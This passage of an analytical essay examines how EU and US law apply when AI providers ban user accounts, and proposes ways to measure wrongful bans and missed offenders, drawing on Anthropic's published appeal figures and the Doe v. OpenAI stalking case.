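| 20 | A free internal complaint, open for at least six months | Online platforms |
| 21 | Access to a certified outside reviewer | Online platforms |
| 23 | Suspension of users who frequently post manifestly illegal content | Online platforms |

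A statement of reasons under Article 17 must include more detail than "a violation of our Usage Policy". The provider must give the facts it relied on, identify the term the user broke, explain why the user's material broke it, disclose any use of automation and list the ways to challenge the decision. It must do this by the day the restriction starts, but does not have to warn the user beforehand. It does not have to give a statement to someone who sends deceptive commercial spam in bulk.

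Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform can't leave complaints entirely to software. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform must promptly reverse any that prove wrong. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body for a nominal fee at most. The platform has to cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

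Article 23 requires platforms to act against some users. Before suspending someone, a platform must warn them and consider how much illegal material they posted, what share of their posts it made up, how serious it was and, where possible, what they intended. Considering the share corrects for heavy use, and AI providers should make the same correction when they count flags. The platform must also temporarily stop handling complaints from people who keep filing manifestly unfounded ones. OpenAI's similar warning may be based on this rule. Article 23 doesn't prevent a platform from permanently banning users under its own terms.

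### Whether the act covers a ban from a chatbot

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a class for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer users. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives its search feature 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, about four times the threshold.

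The designation adds duties that OpenAI must meet by January 2027, but they concern the service as a whole, and none gives a banned user a right to reasons or an appeal. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, lists yearly assessments of risks to fundamental rights and other interests, and access to data for vetted researchers. Hajdari, in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, also reports independent audits and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The audits could help banned users indirectly, because auditors must check compliance with the act's general duties and will therefore have to decide which of those duties apply to OpenAI.

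That is hard to decide because the act doesn't place search engines in any of its groups. If ChatGPT is an intermediary but not a hosting service, Article 17 doesn't apply and OpenAI owes banned users no statement of reasons under the act. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts. In their view, users may not come to ChatGPT for storage, but they implicitly ask OpenAI to keep their conversations because they expect to find them when they return. Other scholars have argued that a language model can't be a host because the model, not the user, writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for ChatGPT's answers but not for users' prompts.

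The argument is persuasive for an ordinary ChatGPT account, since a ban for misuse usually concerns what the user typed. It is weaker for API requests that a provider keeps only to check for abuse, because the customer hasn't asked for that storage.

Articles 20 and 21 are harder to apply, because they cover only online platforms, which the act defines as services that make users' information public. Private prompts don't meet that test. Customers can also build versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, called custom GPTs, and publish them. Lorente and Gardhouse think these do meet the test, at least when anyone can search for them. OpenAI might reply that its catalogue of custom GPTs is exempt, because the act excludes minor, ancillary features that can't technically work without the main service, such as a newspaper's comments section.

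Articles 17 and 20 apply only when a provider restricts a user because information the user provided is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. A prompt asking for malware fits that description, but a failed payment, a Chinese parent company or travel to Moscow doesn't fit it well, even if the user broke a rule.

| Reason for the ban | Statement of reasons | Complaint and outside review |
|---|---|---|
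| A public custom GPT that helps people commit fraud | Probably required | Probably required |
| Private prompts asking for malware | Required if ChatGPT is a hosting service | Probably not required |
| Use from an unsupported country | Probably not required | Probably not required |

The companies' own reports leave the question open. OpenAI's report for 2025 covered ChatGPT, its search feature, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the Sora video tool, but not its API. OpenAI told users that they could challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 and mentioned outside settlement under Article 21. These options may cover only decisions about the forum and public GPTs. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that "some aspects" of Claude.ai are within the act's scope, but doesn't identify them. It does list action against accounts among its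 measures for services within scope.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider the chat function's status unsettled. They note that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions, and that it designated Snapchat for its social network rather than its private messages. A private conversation with a chatbot looks more like private messaging than a social network.

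If ChatGPT is a hosting service, Article 18 also requires OpenAI to promptly inform the authorities when it suspects a crime threatening someone's life. US law has no such general duty, and the Canadian bill that followed the Tumbler Ridge attack wouldn't create one.

A banned European customer loses nothing by asking OpenAI for a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. If OpenAI refuses, the customer can complain to their national regulator, which can pass the case to Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán because OpenAI's European company is Irish. The regulator would examine whether OpenAI broke the act, not whether the customer deserved the ban. The customer can also sue for any loss that a breach caused.

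### Bans that software decides alone

EU data-protection law may be more useful, because it applies whatever kind of service a chatbot is. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary or the person has explicitly consented, but it must then let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

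Courts in Amsterdam have considered how much human involvement is enough. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. In March 2021, the district court accepted that people had made the decisions, because two employees had to agree before Uber permanently deactivated a driver. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023, finding the staff's role little more than symbolic because Uber had not shown what they examined or what qualified them to judge it. It also ruled that the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions. In October 2023, the district court imposed €584,000 in penalties on Uber for failing to comply with the appeal ruling in two drivers' cases.

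An AI provider whose reviewers approve flags without properly checking them would have the same problem. The EU's Court of Justice made the defence harder still in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. A classifier's score might count too.

The main obstacle to challenging a ban under Article 22 of the GDPR is showing that the ban had a significant effect. A driver who loses an Uber account loses income. A freelance programmer who depends on Claude might persuade a court that a ban is comparable, but someone who used the free version to plan holidays probably couldn't. The GDPR also protects only individuals, so a banned start-up can't use Article 22.

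Providers can't withhold all explanation of a ban by calling their detection methods trade secrets. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used her data. If a company says this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This procedure would suit disputed AI bans well, because someone outside the company could check the provider's signals without revealing them to offenders.

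### Contract rules for consumers and businesses

European consumer law can also limit a provider's power to end an account. A 1993 EU directive makes unfair standard terms unenforceable against consumers. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless the company has serious grounds. Consumers could therefore challenge a broad right to terminate "at any time", but a provider that has found a user committing extortion clearly has serious grounds.

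In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in two cases that Facebook could set its own speech rules and suspend people who broke them. But it held Facebook's terms invalid because they didn't commit the company to telling users about a planned suspension, giving the reason and considering their reply. A chatbot provider could argue that private chats are different from the public posts in these cases. Still, the court based its decision on the fairness of standard terms, which chatbot customers also accept.

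Business customers have less protection. A 2019 EU regulation requires marketplaces, app stores and similar services to give a business user 30 days' notice and specific reasons before ending its access, with exceptions, including for repeated violations. The regulation covers only services that connect businesses with consumers, so it applies to a hotel on a booking site but not to a start-up that buys API access. It might apply to a business that sells through an app directory inside a chatbot.

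Even this limited rule may be repealed. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation because newer laws overlap with much of it, though some provisions that other laws rely on would stay in force longer. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree before a repeal takes effect.

### How outside review works for social media

Social media users have had all these rights long enough for us to see how they work in practice. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. Neither figure is the error rate for bans,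 because both combine removed posts with restricted accounts and most people who accept a decision never appeal.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* gives separate figures for accounts. The centre is a certified outside body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not chatbots. Users submit a form for free, and the centre asks the platform for the material behind its decision. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. Decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026.

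The centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, of which over 5,000 were within its scope. It had received the material and judged the merits in fewer than 150 of these eligible disputes, or less than 3%. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of the cases it judged.

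The 35% figure is a poor guide to all suspensions because platforms decided which material to send. They may have sent it most readily when they were confident in their decisions, or they may have sent what was easiest to find.

The centre asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms replied that they couldn't find it, even though the user had supplied all the details the platforms had agreed they needed. Others sent something of little use, such as the user's profile description. Some claimed that Article 21 doesn't cover repeated sharing of possibly violating content, but the centre says it does. This argument would be especially damaging if AI providers adopted it, since many of their bans follow repeated violations.

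Users often get nothing from a default decision, even though it is in their favour. The centre issued 7,378 default decisions across all its disputes, 72% of its decisions. Platforms don't have to follow the centre's decisions and don't consistently tell it whether they have, and frustrated users write to it every week.

The process can work when the centre receives the material. A Romanian user challenged TikTok's suspension of their account for hate speech. The centre examined the post, found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike from the account. TikTok later told the centre it had implemented the decision.

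An outside reviewer of a chatbot ban would need to see more than a single post, because the ban may rest on months of conversation, a payment card and links to other accounts. The provider should therefore save a case file on the day of the ban, with the rule, the relevant messages and the other evidence. If the user consents, the provider could then send the file to the reviewer within days. Users who can export their conversations could also supply much of the context themselves. Judging by the Appeals Centre Europe figures, a provider should probably also face a penalty if it sends nothing. Restoring the account by default would be reasonable in a case of suspected account sharing, but far too dangerous in a case of suspected weapons work.

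### Contract and consumer law in the United States

An AI provider owes its customers no due process under the US Constitution when it acts on its own. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a private company doesn't become an arm of the state just by opening a forum for other people's speech. A federal appeals court applied this to YouTube the following year, when it rejected a free-speech claim by Prager University, a conservative media organisation.

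Contract claims usually fail too. Twitter permanently banned Meghan Murphy, a Canadian writer, over posts about transgender women. She sued for breach of contract and unfair business practices, among other claims, and lost in a California appeals court in 2021. Twitter's terms allowed it to suspend accounts for any reason or none. The court also held that her claims were barred by Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from most lawsuits over information that someone else provides.

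Section 230 may protect AI providers less completely than it protects social media platforms. Banning a user over their prompts resembles banning someone over their posts, because the user wrote them, but banning a user over the model's output is less similar, since the provider's own system helped create the text.

A specific promise is easier to enforce than a general expectation of fairness. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman alleged that her former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her and that a Yahoo employee had promised to have them removed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't block a claim based on that promise. By the same reasoning, a provider that broke a written promise to restore a customer's account could be in a weaker position than one that had promised nothing.

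A banned user who wins a legal claim may not recover much money. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's terms limited its liability to $100 or the customer's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Someone on a $200 monthly plan could recover at most $2,400, even if the ban had cost them a much larger contract. The terms also required private arbitration for most disputes with American customers, which is faster than a lawsuit but rarely produces a public ruling that other customers can use.

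Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices. If a provider advertised that a person reads every appeal when only software did, federal or state authorities could act, and customers could sometimes sue under state law. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise human review, so they wouldn't break a promise by leaving appeals to software. Companies have a reason to make few promises when the law mainly punishes breaking them.

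Discrimination law gives some customers more protection. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by national origin, citizenship or immigration status, among other grounds, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court let someone sue an online payment company whose terms excluded them. A Russian citizen living in San Francisco who lost an account solely because of their passport might therefore have a case, though the provider could have a defense if federal law required the exclusion. The act protects only people within California's jurisdiction, so it wouldn't help the man in New Zealand.

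### When a government orders the ban

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the Constitution bars officials from coercing private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. The National Rifle Association had claimed that a New York regulator pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. An official who threatened an AI provider until it banned a critic would raise the same problem.

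The critic would still have to show that the government caused the ban. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users blamed pressure from federal officials for the removal of their posts. The court ruled against them because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating, so the users couldn't link their particular restrictions to the government. A user who received only a vague ban notice would find that link even harder to prove. This is a good reason for ban notices to disclose any government involvement.

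A formal order makes the government's role clear, but the customer may still have no case. As with challenges to government lists, national security and the courts' narrow review of export controls can block a claim. Foreigners abroad face a more basic problem, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating outside the United States have no First Amendment rights. A First Amendment claim by the customer in Lyon who lost access to Fable 5 in June would probably have failed for that reason alone.

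Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, reported in April that American courts had not definitively settled whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. The best argument that they are is that people have a right to receive information and to write, and someone who uses a chatbot does both. This argument doesn't require the model to have rights.

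### The California stalking case

The best test of these rules is *Doe v. OpenAI*, the San Francisco lawsuit over the alleged stalker whose account OpenAI banned and then restored. Most of what is known about the case comes from allegations by the plaintiff, who is suing anonymously as Jane Doe. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that an automated system banned the account over weapons-related activity in August 2025. It also alleges that a member of the safety team judged the ban a mistake and lifted it the next day, although the user's chats named people he was targeting.

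The reviewer may have been right that the user wasn't working on weapons. But if the allegations are true, the same chats contained evidence of a different violation. A reviewer who checks only whether the original flag was correct can restore the account of someone who is dangerous for another reason.

Doe alleges that he used ChatGPT to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She reported him to OpenAI and says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, then ordered his release because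 the state had taken too long to transfer him there.

According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI says it learned of the situation on April 8 and suspended the account that day. Doe sued the next day. OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with her earlier report, unless the company meant only that it learned of his release on April 8. In the *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), her lawyers asked the court to bar him from all OpenAI products and to order the company to make sure he hadn't opened new accounts.

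On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn kept the suspension in place until the May 6 hearing and ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17. The second order may have affected him more than the first, since he had already lost his account and now his alleged victim's lawyers would read his private conversations. He had no lawyer in court to object.

OpenAI did raise his rights, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The company cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. It argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose was similarly too broad. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because North Carolina's law covered thousands of people and many websites, whereas this order concerned one man, one company's products and about three weeks. Unlike this man,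 though, Packingham had been convicted.

The evidence also shows why somebody should have spoken for him. Doe's lawyers cited a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" to support their claim that ChatGPT had advised him on violent plans. Eugene Volokh read the exhibits and thought the title probably referred to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnea can deprive a fetus of oxygen, though he acknowledged that this was a guess. A judge who saw only the title could have formed a much worse impression of the man, although the alleged threats against Doe would remain even if Volokh was right.

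A better procedure exists for restraining orders against individuals. A California judge can issue a temporary order, usually for about three weeks, without hearing from the accused person. The person must then receive the papers and can answer at a hearing. The court could have required the same here by having someone notify the man of the May 6 hearing and, given his mental state, appointing a lawyer for him. It could also have limited who saw the logs until the hearing.

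News outlets don't appear to have reported what happened on May 6, so it isn't clear whether the restriction continued. Freiberger wrote in *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* that the case might move to California's coordinated proceedings over ChatGPT.

Doe's negligence claim may matter more to other users than the temporary order does. If OpenAI has to pay damages for restoring a banned user who then hurt someone, while a wrongly banned customer can recover at most a year's subscription, every provider will have a financial reason to reject doubtful appeals. Courts could reduce that incentive by considering whether the company investigated carefully, not only whether its decision turned out badly.

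## Counting wrongful bans and missed cases

Nobody outside the companies knows how often AI providers ban the wrong people or how many dangerous users they miss. The best public evidence on wrongful bans comes from Anthropic. Since the second half of 2024, it has published how many accounts it banned in each half-year, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. The last three columns of this table are calculated from those rounded counts.

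| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Appeals that succeeded | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

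Between late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose 25-fold. If Anthropic kept making its earlier kinds of ban at the same volume and with the same results, it overturned about 0.4% of the roughly ten million additional bans, more than three times the earlier rate.

The additional bans may therefore have been less accurate. But reviewers may also have become more willing to admit mistakes, or Anthropic may have issued more bans that are easy to disprove. For example, an adult whom the system classified as under 18 can prove their age with an ID.

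### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Anthropic overturned 0.37% of its 11.4 million account bans, but it may have gotten more than that wrong. People who run accounts in bulk rarely appeal, and their accounts lower the percentage. If 10 million of the banned accounts were bulk registrations that nobody appealed, Anthropic overturned 3% of the remaining bans.

Innocent users may also give up. Some don't know what they are accused of, and others find it easier to open an account with another company.

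Anthropic also doesn't say whether the overturns come from appeals received in the same six months. It updated its page on July 23, about three weeks after the period ended. Someone banned in late June may be counted as a ban in one period and as an overturn in the next. When bans are rising quickly, this delay makes the overturn rate look too low.

The figures also count accounts, and one decision can close many of them. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, the Hacker News user alpinisme describes how about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to emails saying their Claude accounts were suspended. Each email invited the recipient to appeal individually, so alpinisme first assumed the problem was personal. This is one side's account, but it shows how a single mistake could produce 70 wrongful bans and between one and 70 appeals.

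Let a be the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and r the share of those appeals that reviewers grant. If no offenders win their appeals, then

wrongful bans = overturns ÷ (a × r)

Anthropic publishes the overturns but neither a nor r, and the answer depends heavily on both.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans if reviewers grant 80% of their appeals | Wrongful bans if reviewers grant 40% |
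|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105,000 | 210,000 |
| 10% | 525,000 | 1.05 million |
| 3.5% | 1.5 million | 3 million |

A simpler calculation applies the 10.6% success rate of appeals to all 11.4 million bans, which gives about 1.2 million wrongful bans. This assumes that the people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned, so it isn't a reliable estimate. Users who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than people who were reselling accounts, so the true figure is probably lower. But it could be higher, because reviewers may reject appeals from many innocent people.

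Even the 42,000 overturns are only known reversals, and some of those users may have been guilty. The reviewers in the earlier appeals example restore 80% of innocent customers and 5% of offenders. With 398,000 appeals, they would reach 42,000 overturns by restoring about 24,000 innocent customers and 18,000 offenders. Anthropic probably banned at least tens of thousands of people wrongly in those six months, but its figures don't allow a much narrower estimate.

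The overturn rate is also a poor target, because a provider could halve it by rejecting more appeals or hiding the appeal form. The provider would then look more accurate while treating its customers worse.

### Why bans rose eightfold

Anthropic hasn't explained the rise or broken the bans down by reason. It divides its child-safety reports by how it found the material, so it could presumably break down bans in a similar way.

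A wider definition of enforcement might explain part of the increase from 690,000 bans to 1.45 million in late 2025, but not the much larger increase that followed. In 2025, as in its figures for late 2024, Anthropic described its enforcement as action against people who had broken its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added breaches of its terms of service and its supported-region policy. This new description accompanied the figures for late 2025, so the definition had already widened before the larger increase.

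Growth in the number of users probably explains some of the rise in bans. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude sees record subscriber growth* (2026) reported that paid subscriptions had more than doubled in 2026, based on card payments by about 28 million US consumers. That data ended in early March and didn't cover free accounts. Revenue grew faster, reaching about $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). But most of that revenue comes from large businesses, which are far too few to account for millions of bans.

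Repeated bans of the same people could also explain the increase. The fake accounts in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February made up only about 0.2% of the bans, but the campaigns' resellers replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. A network that had to replace 20,000 accounts every week would add 520,000 bans in half a year, and about twenty such networks would explain the whole increase. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login software company Okta, describes a grey market with discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions and customers in China who can't buy access directly. It makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show how many accounts the market uses.

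It seems much more likely that most of the banned accounts were free or mass-produced than that they belonged to ordinary paying customers. The investor research site Sacra estimates that Anthropic had about 40 million smaller customers in September 2026. If most of the banned accounts had belonged to paying customers, Anthropic would have cut off more than a quarter of that number in six months. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many of the banned accounts had ever paid and how many were more than a month old.

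The next figures may be higher still. In August and September, Anthropic expanded its systems for finding and restricting rule-breakers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

### What other companies disclose

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no totals for bans, appeals or overturned bans. Besides child-safety figures, it reports 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026.

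Google says in its threat reports that it disabled accounts, but it doesn't give totals. It publishes better figures for YouTube, where it reports how many videos it removes and how many it reinstates after an appeal.

Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act don't supply the missing figures. Anthropic's report covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. Anthropic warns that the official template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.

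A company may disclose little even when it admits an error. In June, OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", without giving the cause or the number of accounts. Pingoru (2026), a timestamped copy of the notices, shows that OpenAI opened the incident at 1:26pm UTC on June 5. It described the suspensions as mistaken at 3:19pm and declared a full recovery at 4:09pm. Three hours later, its staff were still correcting subscriptions and credits. OpenAI closed the incident at 6:16am the next day, almost 17 hours after opening it.

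Pulsetic's copy lists the same incident as "minor" and gives its length as 2 hours 42 minutes, which covers only the time until the first recovery notice. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell even roughly how many people were suspended.

Users can also lose paid access without a ban, and a count of wrongful bans would leave out those cases. Pulsetic's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) records another OpenAI fault on June 25, which took over ten hours to fix.

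By one measure, disclosure across the industry has got worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each.

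Part of the fall may come from changes in the test. The researchers revised the indicators substantially and had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. The overall score is more useful as evidence about incentives than as a measure of how well a company handles bans, since most of the index concerns other matters. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If that is right, companies will probably publish better figures on bans only if customers demand them or regulators require them.

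### Better ways to count wrongful bans

The most useful measure would be a blind re-review of a random sample of bans. The provider would mix the banned accounts with similar ones that its staff had cleared, then give them all to reviewers who don't know the original decisions. Because the sample is random, the result wouldn't depend on who chooses to appeal.

It would also take little work, since one person spending an hour on each case could review 1,000 of the 11.4 million bans in about half a year. If 30 of those bans were wrong, the error rate would probably be between about 2% and 4%, or between 230,000 and 460,000 wrongful bans. That range is far narrower than the appeals data can give.

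If 95% of banned accounts are bulk accounts, a simple random sample of 1,000 bans will include only about 50 established customers. Finding five mistakes among those 50 would be consistent with an error rate for established customers anywhere from 3% to 22%. The provider should therefore draw separate samples for established customers and for each major ground for banning.

Reviewers' own mistakes also distort the measured error rate. If they wrongly clear 2% of offenders, they will report a 2% error rate even when every ban was correct. Having two people judge each case separately, with a third to resolve disagreements, would reduce these mistakes.

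A second review can't uncover facts that were never in the file. If a provider banned a penetration tester without seeing the client's written permission, another reviewer with the same logs will probably make the same mistake. To find such mistakes, the provider could write to a random sample of banned customers, give them specific reasons for the ban and invite them to send evidence. Some offenders would lie, and some innocent people still wouldn't answer, but the replies would show how many good defences the ordinary appeal process misses.

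Test accounts can show whether a provider wrongly bans particular kinds of user. A tester could open accounts that behave like an authorised security researcher, a crime novelist or a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, and see which ones lose access. Because the tester knows that none of the accounts is being misused, any ban for misuse is a mistake. Test accounts are much less useful for measuring the overall error rate. If none of 300 accounts is banned, the rate for that group could still be as high as about 1%. Across a service with 100 million users, a 1% rate would mean a million people wrongly banned. Outsiders would also need the provider's permission, since running several accounts under false identities would normally break its rules.

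Error rates by country and language would reveal problems that an average hides. Suppose 5% of a provider's bans fall on people who write in one language, and 10% of those bans are wrong, compared with 0.5% of other bans. The overall error rate is just under 1%, although a ban on someone who writes in that language is 20 times as likely to be wrong. Anthropic could start by publishing its overturns by country, as long as it combines small countries to protect privacy. A low overturn rate could mean that users there can't follow the appeal instructions, so the provider would also need blind samples for these groups.

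Time to restoration shows how much harm a wrongful ban did. If 42,000 customers each lose access for two days, they lose 84,000 days in total, compared with about 1.26 million if each waits a month. The provider should measure this time from the ban, not the appeal, until the customer has everything back, including credit and files. It should also publish how long the slowest tenth of customers waited, because a short average can hide some very long delays.

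All these figures would be more credible if an outsider checked them. Research on social media gives some idea of what an audit can find. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the official reports of the eight largest platforms in the EU with 630 million entries in a public database of moderation decisions. The comparison covered the second half of 2025, after the European Commission had introduced a standard format for the reports.

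Researchers found problems in every platform's reporting. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. TikTok sent nothing to the database on 36 days, and X took a median of 31 days to file an entry. Some platforms' reports conflicted with their database entries.

The researchers could find the conflicts because they had two records to compare. Anthropic's 11.4 million is a single total, so nobody can check it the same way. An AI provider could publish an anonymous entry for each ban, giving the reason, the month, the country, whether a person reviewed it and the result of any appeal. Outsiders could then check that the totals add up, but they couldn't tell whether a particular ban was right without reading the conversations. An independent auditor would have to read the case files in confidence. The auditor would also have to draw the sample,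 because a provider could pick the cases it was sure about.

### Counting the users a provider missed

Missed cases are harder to count because offenders who keep their access don't complain. The closest public figure is Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. EconoTimes explains that Anthropic earned this money before it restricted or ended their access, so the estimate measures late detection and leaves out rule-breakers the company hasn't found. Anthropic warns that the estimate may change as monitoring improves.

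Providers also learn of missed cases from later arrests, victims' reports and news of attacks. They should examine each one in the same way, starting with what they knew before the harm occurred.

| What the provider finds in its records | What probably failed |
|---|---|
| No flag on the account | Detection |
| A flag that a reviewer dismissed | Review |
| A victim's report that nobody acted on | Handling of outside reports |
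| A ban, then a second account, as in Tumbler Ridge | Recognising people who return |
| A ban but no referral, and harm outside the service | The choice of response |

A yearly count for each row would show where to spend money. For example, if most of the users who went on to cause harm had already been flagged, a more sensitive detector would help little. The provider should include cases in which the model gave no useful help, but list them separately, since a ban would not have prevented the harm.

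These counts include only harm that somebody noticed and connected to an AI account. A stalking victim may know who is responsible, but a company that loses data may never learn that the thief used a chatbot. The counts are also likely to rise when police start checking suspects' chat histories, even if providers miss no more people than before.

A method that ecologists use to count wild animals can give a rough estimate of how many accounts break the rules, including those the provider missed. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of a second catch are already marked. Suppose a provider's own systems found 800 accounts running scams, while banks and police separately identified 100 scammers' accounts on the same service. If 40 accounts are on both lists, the provider appears to catch about 40% of scam accounts. The total would then be about 2,000 (800 ×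 100 ÷ 40). The provider would have missed about 1,200 of them, including 60 that the banks and police identified.

This method works only if being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. Careless scammers are probably easier for both the provider and the police to find. The lists would then overlap too much, and the method would underestimate the number missed. It is also useless for attacks so rare that the second list contains only two or three people.

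Reading random accounts is a poor way to look for rare misuse. In the earlier example of a provider with 100 million accounts, only about 1 in 200,000 unflagged accounts belongs to an offender, so staff would have to read conversations from about 200,000 accounts on average, nearly all belonging to innocent people, to find one. Among accounts whose flags reviewers dismissed, about 1 in 100 belongs to an offender. Re-examining 1,000 of these accounts would turn up about ten missed cases, and staff have already looked at them once.

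A provider can test its detection systems by planting accounts that imitate offenders. If authorised testers run 200 accounts that each attempt a known kind of fraud, and the systems catch 150, the detection rate for that kind of fraud is about 75%. The staff who review flagged accounts shouldn't know which ones are tests. This rate will probably be too high for skilled criminals, because testers can imitate only the methods they know about.
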